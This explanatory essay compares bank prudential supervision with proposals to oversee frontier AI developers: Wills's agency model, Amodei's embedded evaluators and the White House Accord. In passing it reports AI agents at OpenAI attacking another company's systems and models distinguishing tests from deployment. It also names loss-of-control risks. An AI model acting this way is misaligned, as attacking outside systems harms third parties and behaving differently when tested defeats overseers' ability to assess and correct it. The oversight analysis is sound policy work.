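# Prudential supervision of banks as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

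## What bank supervision is and why it exists

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by government officials who can demand private information and who use judgment about when to step in. Examiners inspect the banks but do not run them. According to the Federal Reserve's public introduction, *About Bank Supervision*, examiners learn a bank's business and main risks, assess how well its managers control those risks and whether it has enough money and managerial skill, and require it to fix any shortcomings. People in the field call this work "prudential" because it concerns whether managers run a bank prudently enough for it to survive, rather than whether they treat customers fairly. The US legal standard is called "safety and soundness".

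Since 2025, several writers have proposed similar government oversight of the companies building the most capable AI systems. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills traces the approach to banking and says it combines strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it.

### Rules, supervision, enforcement and audit

People often confuse bank supervision with rule-making, enforcement and auditing. Rule-making sets requirements for every bank of a given kind. Supervision deals with individual banks and whatever examiners find there. Enforcement begins when an agency uses its formal legal powers, for instance to issue a binding order, impose a fine or remove a manager. Auditing is done by a private accounting firm, which the bank hires to check that its published accounts give a fair picture and which cannot make the bank change its business.

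Suppose a bank lends heavily against office buildings. A rule sets how much of the owners' money must back those loans, and the auditor checks that the accounts value them properly. An examiner from the supervisory agency reads the loan files and notices that the lending team has doubled its volume without adding anyone to check the borrowers. The examiner tells management to fix this, although no regulation sets the size of such a team. If management stalls, the agency can move from supervision to enforcement and order the change.

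The Federal Reserve's introduction compares bank supervisors with referees, who give players increasingly stern warnings. Unlike referees, examiners can also object to conduct that breaks no rules. In his July 2026 paper *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, treats this power as the distinctive part of the job. He adds that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, but that banks usually act on it anyway.

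In the United States, three federal agencies supervise banks, and a bank's charter determines which one supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. The states also have their own agencies. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks. Officials from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that responsibility for regulating banks remains largely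 national.

### Why governments supervise banks

Deposit insurance removes most depositors' reason to care how their bank behaves. Insured depositors get their money back even if the bank fails, so they have less cause to withdraw when they suspect reckless lending and may go on funding a bank that takes excessive risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Banks can also borrow from the Federal Reserve when they run short of cash, and lenders to the very largest banks may be less cautious because they expect the government to rescue those banks. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, an American Affairs review of a history of the subject, sets out the standard argument that shareholders collect the gains when a gamble pays off, while the government bears much of the loss when it fails.

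A failing bank also harms people who never dealt with it. Its creditors may fail too, and investors may pull their money out of other banks just because they resemble it. If it has to sell assets quickly at low prices, every other firm that must value the same assets at market prices takes a loss. When many banks weaken at once, sound businesses and households cannot borrow, which deepens a recession. The bank's owners stand to lose only their own stake, so they have no reason to consider these harms when deciding how much risk to take.

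So far these are arguments for having rules. To explain why officials should also examine banks from the inside, Tarullo points to two features of the business. First, bank balance sheets are opaque. An outside investor can see what share of the assets are loans, and perhaps even that they are loans on commercial property, but not how carefully the bank vetted the borrowers or what the buildings would sell for today. Most products show their faults fairly soon after they are made, but the borrower on a bad loan may pay on time for years, until a downturn comes. Second, banks can change their business quickly. A manufacturer needs time to switch to a new product, but a bank's main input is money, which managers can quickly redirect to a promising area of lending.

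### What the rules cannot measure

Tarullo's central point is that bank rules try to limit a risk of failure that nobody can observe. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney and compare it with the legal maximum. But a rule that capped a bank's risk of failure at, say, 1% would be unenforceable, because no agency could tell whether the bank was complying. Regulators therefore write rules about stand-ins that they can observe, chiefly a bank's liquidity (its ability to meet demands for cash) and its capital.

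Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and creditors do. Regulators assign each class of asset a risk weight, based mostly on how that class has performed in the past, and for each asset they require:

capital = minimum ratio × risk weight × value of the asset

For example, if the minimum ratio is 8%, a bank needs $4 million of capital for $100 million of home mortgages weighted at 50%. It needs $8 million for the same amount of business lending weighted at 100%.

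The capital requirement works only if its weights fit the loans a bank actually makes, and a bank can legally make loans that the weights don't fit. Tarullo's clearest case is the credit line, a promise to lend on request. The first international capital rules gave a weight of zero to lines of up to a year and 50% to longer ones. Regulators had presumably set the zero weight by looking at lines of all lengths up to a year. Banks then began to write many lines lasting just under a year, which carried more risk than the mix the regulators had in mind and still required no capital. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators closed that gap by requiring capital for all committed lines. Tarullo now hears of banks offering lines that are "uncommitted" on paper, with an informal assurance that the bank will honor them. Banks do not formally report such lines, so only someone with inside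 access to the bank is likely to notice them.

A bank can also have too little capital without evading the rules. Risk weights are set on the assumption that the bank checked its borrowers competently, and if it did not, its capital will fall short of the losses. The largest banks are allowed to use their own statistical models to calculate part of the requirement, and a flawed model can understate it. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had reported capital well above the minimum because the rules for banks of its size let it leave out losses on bonds it had not sold. Regulators also have a cruder measure, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. It requires as much capital against a Treasury bill as against an unsecured loan to a start-up, so most regulators keep it as a backstop.

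Tarullo derives from this a purpose for supervision, which he thinks neither Congress nor the agencies have supplied. A bank that took no risk could hold only government debt and would make no loans, so banks that provide credit must run some risk of failure. The capital and liquidity rules reflect a decision about how much of that risk to accept. In his view, supervisors should stop banks from undermining that decision, whether deliberately or through incompetence. They should not use their discretion to effectively raise the requirements, or to steer banks away from lawful business that does not threaten their soundness. Tarullo also expects this division of labor between rules and supervision to cost less, because correcting one bank is cheaper than tightening a rule for all banks in anticipation of evasion by a few. Where no rule applies, examiners have to weigh the risk of failure against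 the benefits of credit themselves.

The historians Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, whose book is reviewed in American Affairs, doubt that any single purpose fits supervision, which they describe as "resistant to efforts to impose a single defining ethos". In the 1930s Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve, wanted to use examiners to encourage lending when the economy needed it. Leo Crowley at the FDIC wanted them to discourage risk regardless of the economy, unsurprisingly, since the FDIC's insurance fund gained little when a bank's risks paid off. During the Second World War supervisors urged banks to buy government bonds. This history does not strictly conflict with Tarullo's account, because he is proposing what supervision should be for, not describing how governments have used it. But it gives some reason to doubt that officials would keep to a narrow purpose once a government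 had another use for them.

### A short history

Banks supervised one another by private agreement before federal supervision of the kind that exists now. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments with one another, examined its members when rumors spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. State governments began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

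The early OCC had a serious weakness in that it had almost no sanction except closing a bank. National banks issued their own paper money and had to deposit government bonds with the Treasury to back it. The Comptroller could close a bank that broke this or another statutory requirement, but closing it over a modest breach could leave a growing town without its source of credit, so the Comptroller often let breaches pass. Examiners could also demand that an imprudent bank change its ways. If the bank ignored them, the OCC could take legal action only if the bank was also violating the statute and the Comptroller was willing to close it.

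Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, after a run of banking panics. The Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2025) counts eight in Manhattan alone between 1863 and 1911. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country to halt a wave of withdrawals, and years of examination records helped officials decide which banks could reopen quickly. The FDIC was created the same year and began with a drastic remedy, the power to end a bank's deposit insurance.

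Congress added powers of intermediate strength later. In 1966 it let the agencies remove officials responsible for serious misconduct and order banks to stop unsafe or unsound practices. In 1978 it widened the removal power, added fines, and called for uniform standards of examination, from which the present rating system, CAMELS, developed. Detailed rules came last. Until the 1980s minimum capital ratios were only guidelines, and a bank that fell below one could expect questions from its supervisor. The first binding capital regulation dates from 1985, and the rules on banks now fill half a dozen volumes of the federal code. As a result, supervisors have far more tools than they had in the 1960s, but the main decision about how safe banks should be is now made in regulations rather than by supervisors.

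"Unsafe or unsound practice", the central legal phrase, had no binding regulatory definition until August 2026. Under a joint OCC and FDIC rule, described in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to do so if it continues. A likely and material loss to the insurance fund also counts, but damage to the bank's reputation alone does not. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The definition is meant to bring certainty, but examiners will still have to judge how likely harm is, which is close to the quantity that Tarullo argues no one can observe.

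### Confidential supervisory information

Nearly everything that passes between a bank and its supervisor is confidential. The Federal Reserve's confidentiality rules, set out in *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020), cover examination reports, supervisory letters and assessments, and any part of another document that would reveal their contents. This material belongs to the Federal Reserve Board even when it is in the bank's own files. A bank may show it to directors, staff, lawyers and auditors who need it for their work, but if the bank is subpoenaed for it, it must ordinarily decline and refer the matter to the Board. The rules don't cover documents that a bank writes for its own business purposes and that reveal none of this material.

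The secrecy is useful because bankers speak more freely to an examiner who will not repeat what they say, and because news of a poor rating could set off a run. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether supervision works. Tarullo observes that the public usually sees how a bank was supervised only after it has failed, when an inspector general must report on any failure that causes a material loss to the insurance fund. Those reports mostly cover small banks and necessarily leave out the failures that examiners prevented.

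A supervisor's files are also valuable to thieves. In the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026), the three federal agencies discussed ways to reduce the amount of sensitive material they collect and store, and committed to telling affected banks of a material breach within 72 hours. Wills expects the same risk of theft if officials gain access to AI companies' secrets.

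### Frontier developers and the dangers that concern overseers

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) already gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, but that is different from supervising AI developers the way governments supervise banks.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack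 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

Misuse is the best documented danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes criminals and state-linked attackers using AI in their operations. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Another danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Using AI to speed up AI research could also leave overseers less time to examine one generation of models before the next arrives. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, concludes from model tests, incident records and expert assessments that the pressure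 from frontier risks is rising.

Tarullo's problem of measurement is harder to solve for AI. Nobody can observe the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so California's law uses the amount of computing used in training as a proxy, and developers use the results of safety tests. The International AI Safety Report warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. Bank examiners do not have this second problem, because a mortgage does not change when someone reviews it. AI developers also take no insured deposits, so the case for supervising them has to rest on the harm they could do to outsiders, how little outsiders can see, and how fast the risk can grow.

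## The proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

Everyone who wants to apply bank supervision to AI agrees that outsiders need to see inside the companies, but they disagree about who the outsiders should be and whether they should have the power to block what a company does. Wills and two professors at the Wharton School would give the job to government officials. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, first proposed private evaluators who could inspect and report but not give orders, and later added a government power to block models. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rikard Rosenbacke and three colleagues propose a team, independent of the developer, that could halt certain decisions, at first under a contract and later under a law.

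### Supervision by a government agency

Wills would start with a law that forbids developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. A supervised developer would send officials regular reports on its work, safety measures and test results. The officials could ask for more information about anything that worried them, sit in on internal meetings and read the developer's documents about what its models can do.

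Wills expects that supervisors would at first mostly learn how developers work and pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could use stronger powers, such as delaying a release, requiring changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoking a license. They could also stagger a release so that institutions vital to public safety had time to adapt before a new capability became widely available. And they would hear about unannounced models that a company was using internally, which an agency that only reviewed products before sale might never see.

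Because of this flexibility, a developer may not know what it has to do to comply, and officials may treat similar conduct differently. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that supervision should be used only when no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Wills argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. But it is hard to show that nothing else would work when governments have tried so few other approaches.

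A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each developer its own permanent team of officials. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Because supervision this intensive is expensive, nuclear power is the only industry outside finance that has it.

Proponents argue that supervising AI developers is worth the money for the same reasons as in industries such as banking. A company can learn to satisfy a fixed set of reporting requirements without becoming safer, but it cannot prepare for every question a supervisor might ask. Even the people who build the technology understand it poorly, so supervisors need time to get to know each company. Conditions can also change between scheduled inspections, for instance when a developer uses a new model for its own research before selling it. An accident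 could cost far more than the supervisors' salaries, and there are few companies to supervise, perhaps three to six in the United States.

If frontier capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, there may be too many developers for each to have its own supervisory team, and officials would have to reserve full supervision for a few. Finance and nuclear power are also weaker precedents than they seem. They may have permanent supervisors because bank runs and reactor accidents frightened voters, not because anyone calculated that the benefits exceeded the costs. Nuclear inspectors also have an agreed measure of danger, the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core. AI has no equivalent, which makes detailed rules hard to write but also gives examiners less information to base their judgments on.

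Wharton professors Peter Conti-Brown and Kevin Werbach (2026) brought the idea to a general audience in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in May. Conti-Brown is one of the two historians who doubt that bank supervision has ever had a single purpose. He and Werbach still think it is a better model for AI than product-safety laws or an agency that approves products the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. They write that banks are "too complex to govern through legislated rules alone" and "too dynamic for one-time approval". The Senate would confirm the leaders of their proposed agency and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day politics. Industry fees could fund the agency.

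*Experts Everywhere*, a blog post that quotes and attacks the op-ed, objects that examiners did not prevent the failures of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic. Those banks made the basic error of letting their short-term borrowing and long-term lending get badly out of balance. The post also argues that the federal government cannot protect AI secrets from Chinese spies or its own employees. The bank failures are a serious problem for any argument that relies on the banking record. The security objection also applies to private evaluators, and supervisors could reduce the risk by examining a model at the developer's offices without taking a copy.

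### Evaluators without the power to stop a model

Amodei's first plan came after AI agents being tested at OpenAI had attacked another company's systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that AI was now speeding up its own development and that companies had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The plan's first step was for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff. Anthropic committed itself to this step and called on governments to require it of other developers. The later steps were common standards and limits on the pace of development for companies in democratic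 countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thought the comparison with banking was misleading. Hill's comments to CNBC appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's report. Bank supervisors can order a bank to drop a line of business or limit its growth, while the proposed evaluators could only investigate and report. If Anthropic also chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore them, Hill said, they would look much like an internal compliance department, which the company could set up without government help.

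Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could put pressure on developers by publishing their findings with limited redactions. Bank examiners can't do this to banks because they must keep nearly everything secret. A developer might well delay a release to avoid a damaging report. But publicity works best on a company that cares about its reputation for safety, and only after the evaluators have found something they can explain to the public.

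*Who Can Say No?*, written in October, calls for "a supervisor, not an evaluator". This would be a team inside each developer with an employee's access, independent funding and the power, now missing, to halt a short, published list of actions. The team could stop a training run above a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated test environment. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person with the power to stop these actions would not report to the chief executive.

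The paper proposes introducing these measures in stages. Each developer would first publish who can stop what, who is responsible for each important decision, and how long each model took to build and to check. Developers would then sign a contract giving outsiders the power to stop their work. It would take effect only when enough developers had signed, so that no company had to hold back while its rivals carried on. The authors admit that a company that could lose years of work if stopped might withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so they expect that a law will eventually be needed. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

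Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moved some way toward this position at the end of November. It outlines a law built on five principles, which Stanton sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026):

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
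- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*.
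- Limits on the pace of the whole industry would prevent developers from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities.

This answers much of Hill's objection, since the government could now stop a model. But the people with continuing access to the model still wouldn't be the ones with the power to stop it. A bank examiner who finds a problem works for the agency that can act on it. Under Amodei's principles, an embedded evaluator who noticed something alarming in March might have to persuade a different organization to intervene, one that might not have planned to test the model until June. Amodei writes that companies should share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", which leaves open whether the agency would see what the evaluators see.

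### The White House Accord and New York's office

The United States already has a voluntary national scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. They agreed to four layers of oversight that include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They have until December 31 to hire the external auditors. They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

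The Accord resembles a bank audit more than bank supervision, because the company hires the auditor and no official gains the power to order changes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may prove too harsh, because the auditors could gather the kind of evidence a later supervisor would need, and the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

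New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates an office for frontier AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they will not need the office's approval to release a model. The office will issue annual reports, and the attorney general can seek fines. The office's staff will have colleagues who examine financial firms, but because the act relies mainly on disclosure, the office will begin with much less power over an AI developer than the department has over a bank.

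### Other ways to decide

The main alternative to supervision is approval before release, which makes a company wait until the agency agrees rather than letting it go ahead unless an official objects. Anthropic itself proposed something close to this in June 2026. The Decoder reports that Amodei based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. Qualified outside organizations would test the most capable models, and the government could block or delay those that posed a catastrophic risk.

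An approval system gives everyone a clear point of decision, and if the agency is slow, the delay errs on the side of caution. Such a system suits products that stay the same after inspection and do little harm before it. AI doesn't reliably meet either condition, because a developer can use a model internally for months before asking to sell it. That is presumably why Amodei's November principles also cover training and internal use.

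Much also depends on what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before release. The center could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. A government could therefore weaken the requirement by cutting the center's budget.

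The industry could also supervise itself under government oversight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, watches for manipulation in US securities markets and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar body for AI could hire quickly and pay well. But FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms, none of which can easily dictate its decisions. An AI body with half a dozen important members would have to discipline companies that supplied much of its money and expertise, and each member would be judging its direct competitors.

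Governments could instead license private verifiers and require developers to hire one, a design known as a regulatory market. The government would set the goals and supervise the verifiers, which would check the developers. *Who Can Say No?* notes that a scientific panel established by the United Nations includes this design among the options for AI. Competition might produce better tests, but developers would have a reason to choose the least demanding verifier, so the government would still need enough expertise to notice when one was too lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that it is worth building a new private industry to assess roughly five developers, when government assessors might be faster and more independent.

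In a 2025 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company and not the model, using a trigger such as the company's total spending on AI research. A threshold based on training can miss a model that gains ability in other ways, for instance by taking longer on each answer. A company's budget changes less from one product to the next. Bank supervisors likewise oversee the whole bank rather than approving each loan. Wills's proposal combines the two approaches, since training a large model would trigger supervision but officials would then oversee the company. Anthropic's June framework also combines them. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or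 spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

### What a developer would get in return

Banks accept supervision in exchange for a charter, deposit insurance and access to central bank loans, and the government can take these benefits away. A bank that lost its deposit insurance would soon lose its depositors, which is probably one reason banks do what examiners ask even when the law doesn't require it.

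Under the ban that Wills proposes, a company would need permission to work at the frontier, just as a bank needs a charter, so the threat to revoke that permission would be serious. But permission would only restore a freedom that developers have today, and it would come with nothing comparable to deposit insurance. A developer would therefore have more reason than a bank to fight or avoid the law. Some lenders already escape bank supervision by raising money without taking deposits, and a developer might similarly train models just below the threshold or in another country.

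*Who Can Say No?* suggests a substitute from the private economy, in which investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers would refuse to deal with a developer that does not accept supervision. This comes closer to the hold that deposit insurance gives the government over a bank, because a developer constantly needs money and computing power. But these firms would have to turn away business. The same paper observes that investors have bet heavily on speed, and it is not obvious why they would insist on supervision that could slow their own investments.

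Congress could instead offer developers legal protection, either by overriding state AI laws or by limiting lawsuits against developers that comply with federal rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. He thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. By contrast, in passages from Amodei's November essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says that federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. This approach would leave the public with more protection, but Congress would have less to offer the industry in exchange for its consent.

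The most valuable thing the government could offer AI developers may be permission to slow down together. Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Parekh reports Amodei as saying that this is a long time when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a supervisor imposed the same delay on everyone, each company could do more safety work without losing its place. Competitors who are further behind might reasonably object to the government helping the leaders stay ahead.

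### The charge that supervision protects the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Others had made similar complaints about the September plan. *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma* (Webster, 2026) asked why a plan from the leading laboratories would benefit the frontrunners. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

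Part of the complaint, as Hill observes, is that continuous supervision is expensive and can favor large banks, which can absorb the expense, over smaller ones. *Who Can Say No?* concedes that the same is true of supervising AI developers. It proposes adjusting the rules to a developer's capabilities and letting smaller companies share supervisory services, but says these measures would only narrow the gap between large and small companies.

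The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Anthropic's June thresholds would leave out nearly every start-up. This is a good answer for companies that never intend to train a frontier model, but a weaker one for a company about to cross the threshold, which would take on the full burden just as it began to compete with the leaders. Even so, a developer spending $1 billion a year on research could afford to answer an examiner's questions, and delay would probably hurt it more than the direct expense.

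Which companies a rule would slow most depends on its design. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, which Parekh describes as applying to models that advance the frontier. A law that used the same test would delay the leader but not companies that were catching up, so it would shrink the leader's advantage. Safety tests and security requirements would probably have the opposite effect. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved, and a newcomer would struggle to match that.

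The rest of the complaint is about who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger the public. That supports having a law, but not necessarily Anthropic's draft. Officials who depend on the companies to explain the technology will struggle to write a different one. Wills's gradual approach would help, because supervisors would build their own knowledge before the government settled on detailed rules, although they would have to learn much of it from the companies they were overseeing.

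## Continuous examination and examiners inside the firm

Bank supervisors also learn much of what they know from the firms they oversee, through a yearly routine. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes that routine at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which in February 2016 supervised twelve of the sixteen firms that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system. New York Fed staff wrote the paper to explain what examiners do, without judging how well it works.

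Small banks still get the traditional full examination once a year, which assesses the bank as it stood on a particular date. A large bank has a dedicated team of examiners who follow it all year.

### One year at a large bank

The team begins by listing the bank's main risks. Its leader then drafts a plan of what the team will monitor, which subjects it will examine closely and how much time it will give to projects covering several banks. For the most important firms, a committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and discusses them with the team leader twice a year. The bank doesn't see the plan. The team often doesn't have time to examine everything worth examining, and a good plan leaves some hours free for surprises.

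Examiners spend most of the year on what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. They receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on the bank's performance, risks and internal controls, and can ask for any other report or data the bank produces. They pay particular attention to papers written for senior managers and directors, because these show what those people knew when they made a decision. There is too much material to study it all in detail, so examiners mainly look for changes.

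Examiners also hold regular meetings at every level of the bank. The team leader meets the chief executive and the directors, financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and other examiners meet the heads of the businesses they follow. Some meetings have no agenda, which lets an examiner ask people how they got comfortable with a recent decision. Examiners often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble.

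If something worries the team, it can look more closely without opening a formal examination. It might hold extra meetings, request special data and check a sample of transactions. Teams often prefer this because it is quicker to start and easier to adjust. A formal examination takes longer but secures the staff time needed to finish it.

A "target" examination, which checks how a bank handles one subject, goes through a fixed series of steps:

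- The team sends the bank a letter announcing the examination and asking for information.
- It writes a memo setting out the purpose of the examination, the questions it must answer and the procedures it will follow.
- Examiners do the work and write up their conclusions, which colleagues and managers review.
- They present the results to the bank in a close-out meeting.
- A formal report then tells the bank what they found. If the bank has to correct something, its directors hear about it in writing, normally with a deadline.

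An examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. They spend much of that time requesting and interpreting documents, and drafting and redrafting the report. This structure makes it hard to cut corners, but it also means a small problem can take nearly as much effort as a large one.

In a horizontal examination, supervisors look at the same subject at several banks at once. This helps them tell whether one bank's practice is unusual and can reveal a danger that many banks share. Supervisors gave this work more weight after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when critics said they had studied banks one by one and missed the risks between them. The largest programs recur every year, such as the Federal Reserve's review of how banks plan their capital, which covered 33 firms in 2016.

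Formal examinations are a small part of the job, according to the New York Fed's time records for 2014. Staff assigned to the most important firms worked the equivalent of about 190 full-time jobs. Routine monitoring and miscellaneous work took about 60% of that time, horizontal work 16%, examinations of single firms 13% and the closer informal reviews 11%. At the end of the cycle, the team uses all of this work to propose a rating for the bank.

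### How many examiners, and where they sit

In 2014, the New York Fed had slightly more supervisors for each of its largest firms, some of which were not banks, than the 15 to 20 that supporters of supervising AI developers cite. Each firm had a dedicated team of 8 to 21 people, with an average of 12. On average, another nine specialists covered particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash. The supervision group had about 675 staff at the end of 2014, some 75 fewer than at its peak in 2011. Since then, the number and complexity of large banks have grown faster than supervisory teams.

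These examiners used to work mainly inside the banks. Until about 2014, New York Fed teams had offices at the firms they supervised, which gave them ready access to senior managers and internal computer systems. Team members spent roughly 90% of their hours there in the decade before 2014, but about 55% in 2014. By then they could reach most of a bank's systems remotely, and the New York Fed was moving them permanently to its own offices. It wanted examiners of different banks to share what they knew, and to be less likely to adopt the outlook of the firm they supervised (an aspect of regulatory capture).

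The OCC still tends to station examiners permanently at large banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Examiners on site can get answers quickly and may pick up things that never reach a formal report, though working from the agency's offices makes it easier to compare banks and probably makes their judgment more independent. Since nearly all of a bank's records are digital, either arrangement can work if examiners can see whatever they ask for. Nuclear inspectors have a stronger reason to be on site because they need to look at the machinery.

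An AI developer's records are digital too, so most of its supervisors could also work elsewhere. The main exception is examiners who need to study a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect stolen the model, so these examiners should work at the developer's premises for security rather than to be near its managers.

### What examiners would need to see at an AI developer

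Bank examiners mainly check that a bank has a sound process for managing its own risks, and they look at the underlying data when something seems wrong. An AI supervisor could work the same way, starting with the developer's procedures and then repeating a safety test if its result was surprising. To do that, examiners would need whatever evidence the company's own safety staff rely on, or ought to rely on:

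- *Evaluation results.* These are the developer's tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Examiners would also need to know how the tests were run, since a weak test can make a capable model look harmless.
- *Logs.* Records of what models did would help examiners investigate incidents. They would include the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but not the identities of customers.
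- *Models without safeguards.* A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still have the dangerous knowledge. Testing a version that does not refuse shows what a user could get if the safeguards failed.
- *Weights.* Access to the weights lets specialists study a model's internal workings as well as its answers.
- *Internal use.* Examiners would need to know what the company's own staff use its models for, especially in AI research, and which models it has not released.

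A developer's best model may not be on sale. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's August 2026 report calls only "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already announced.

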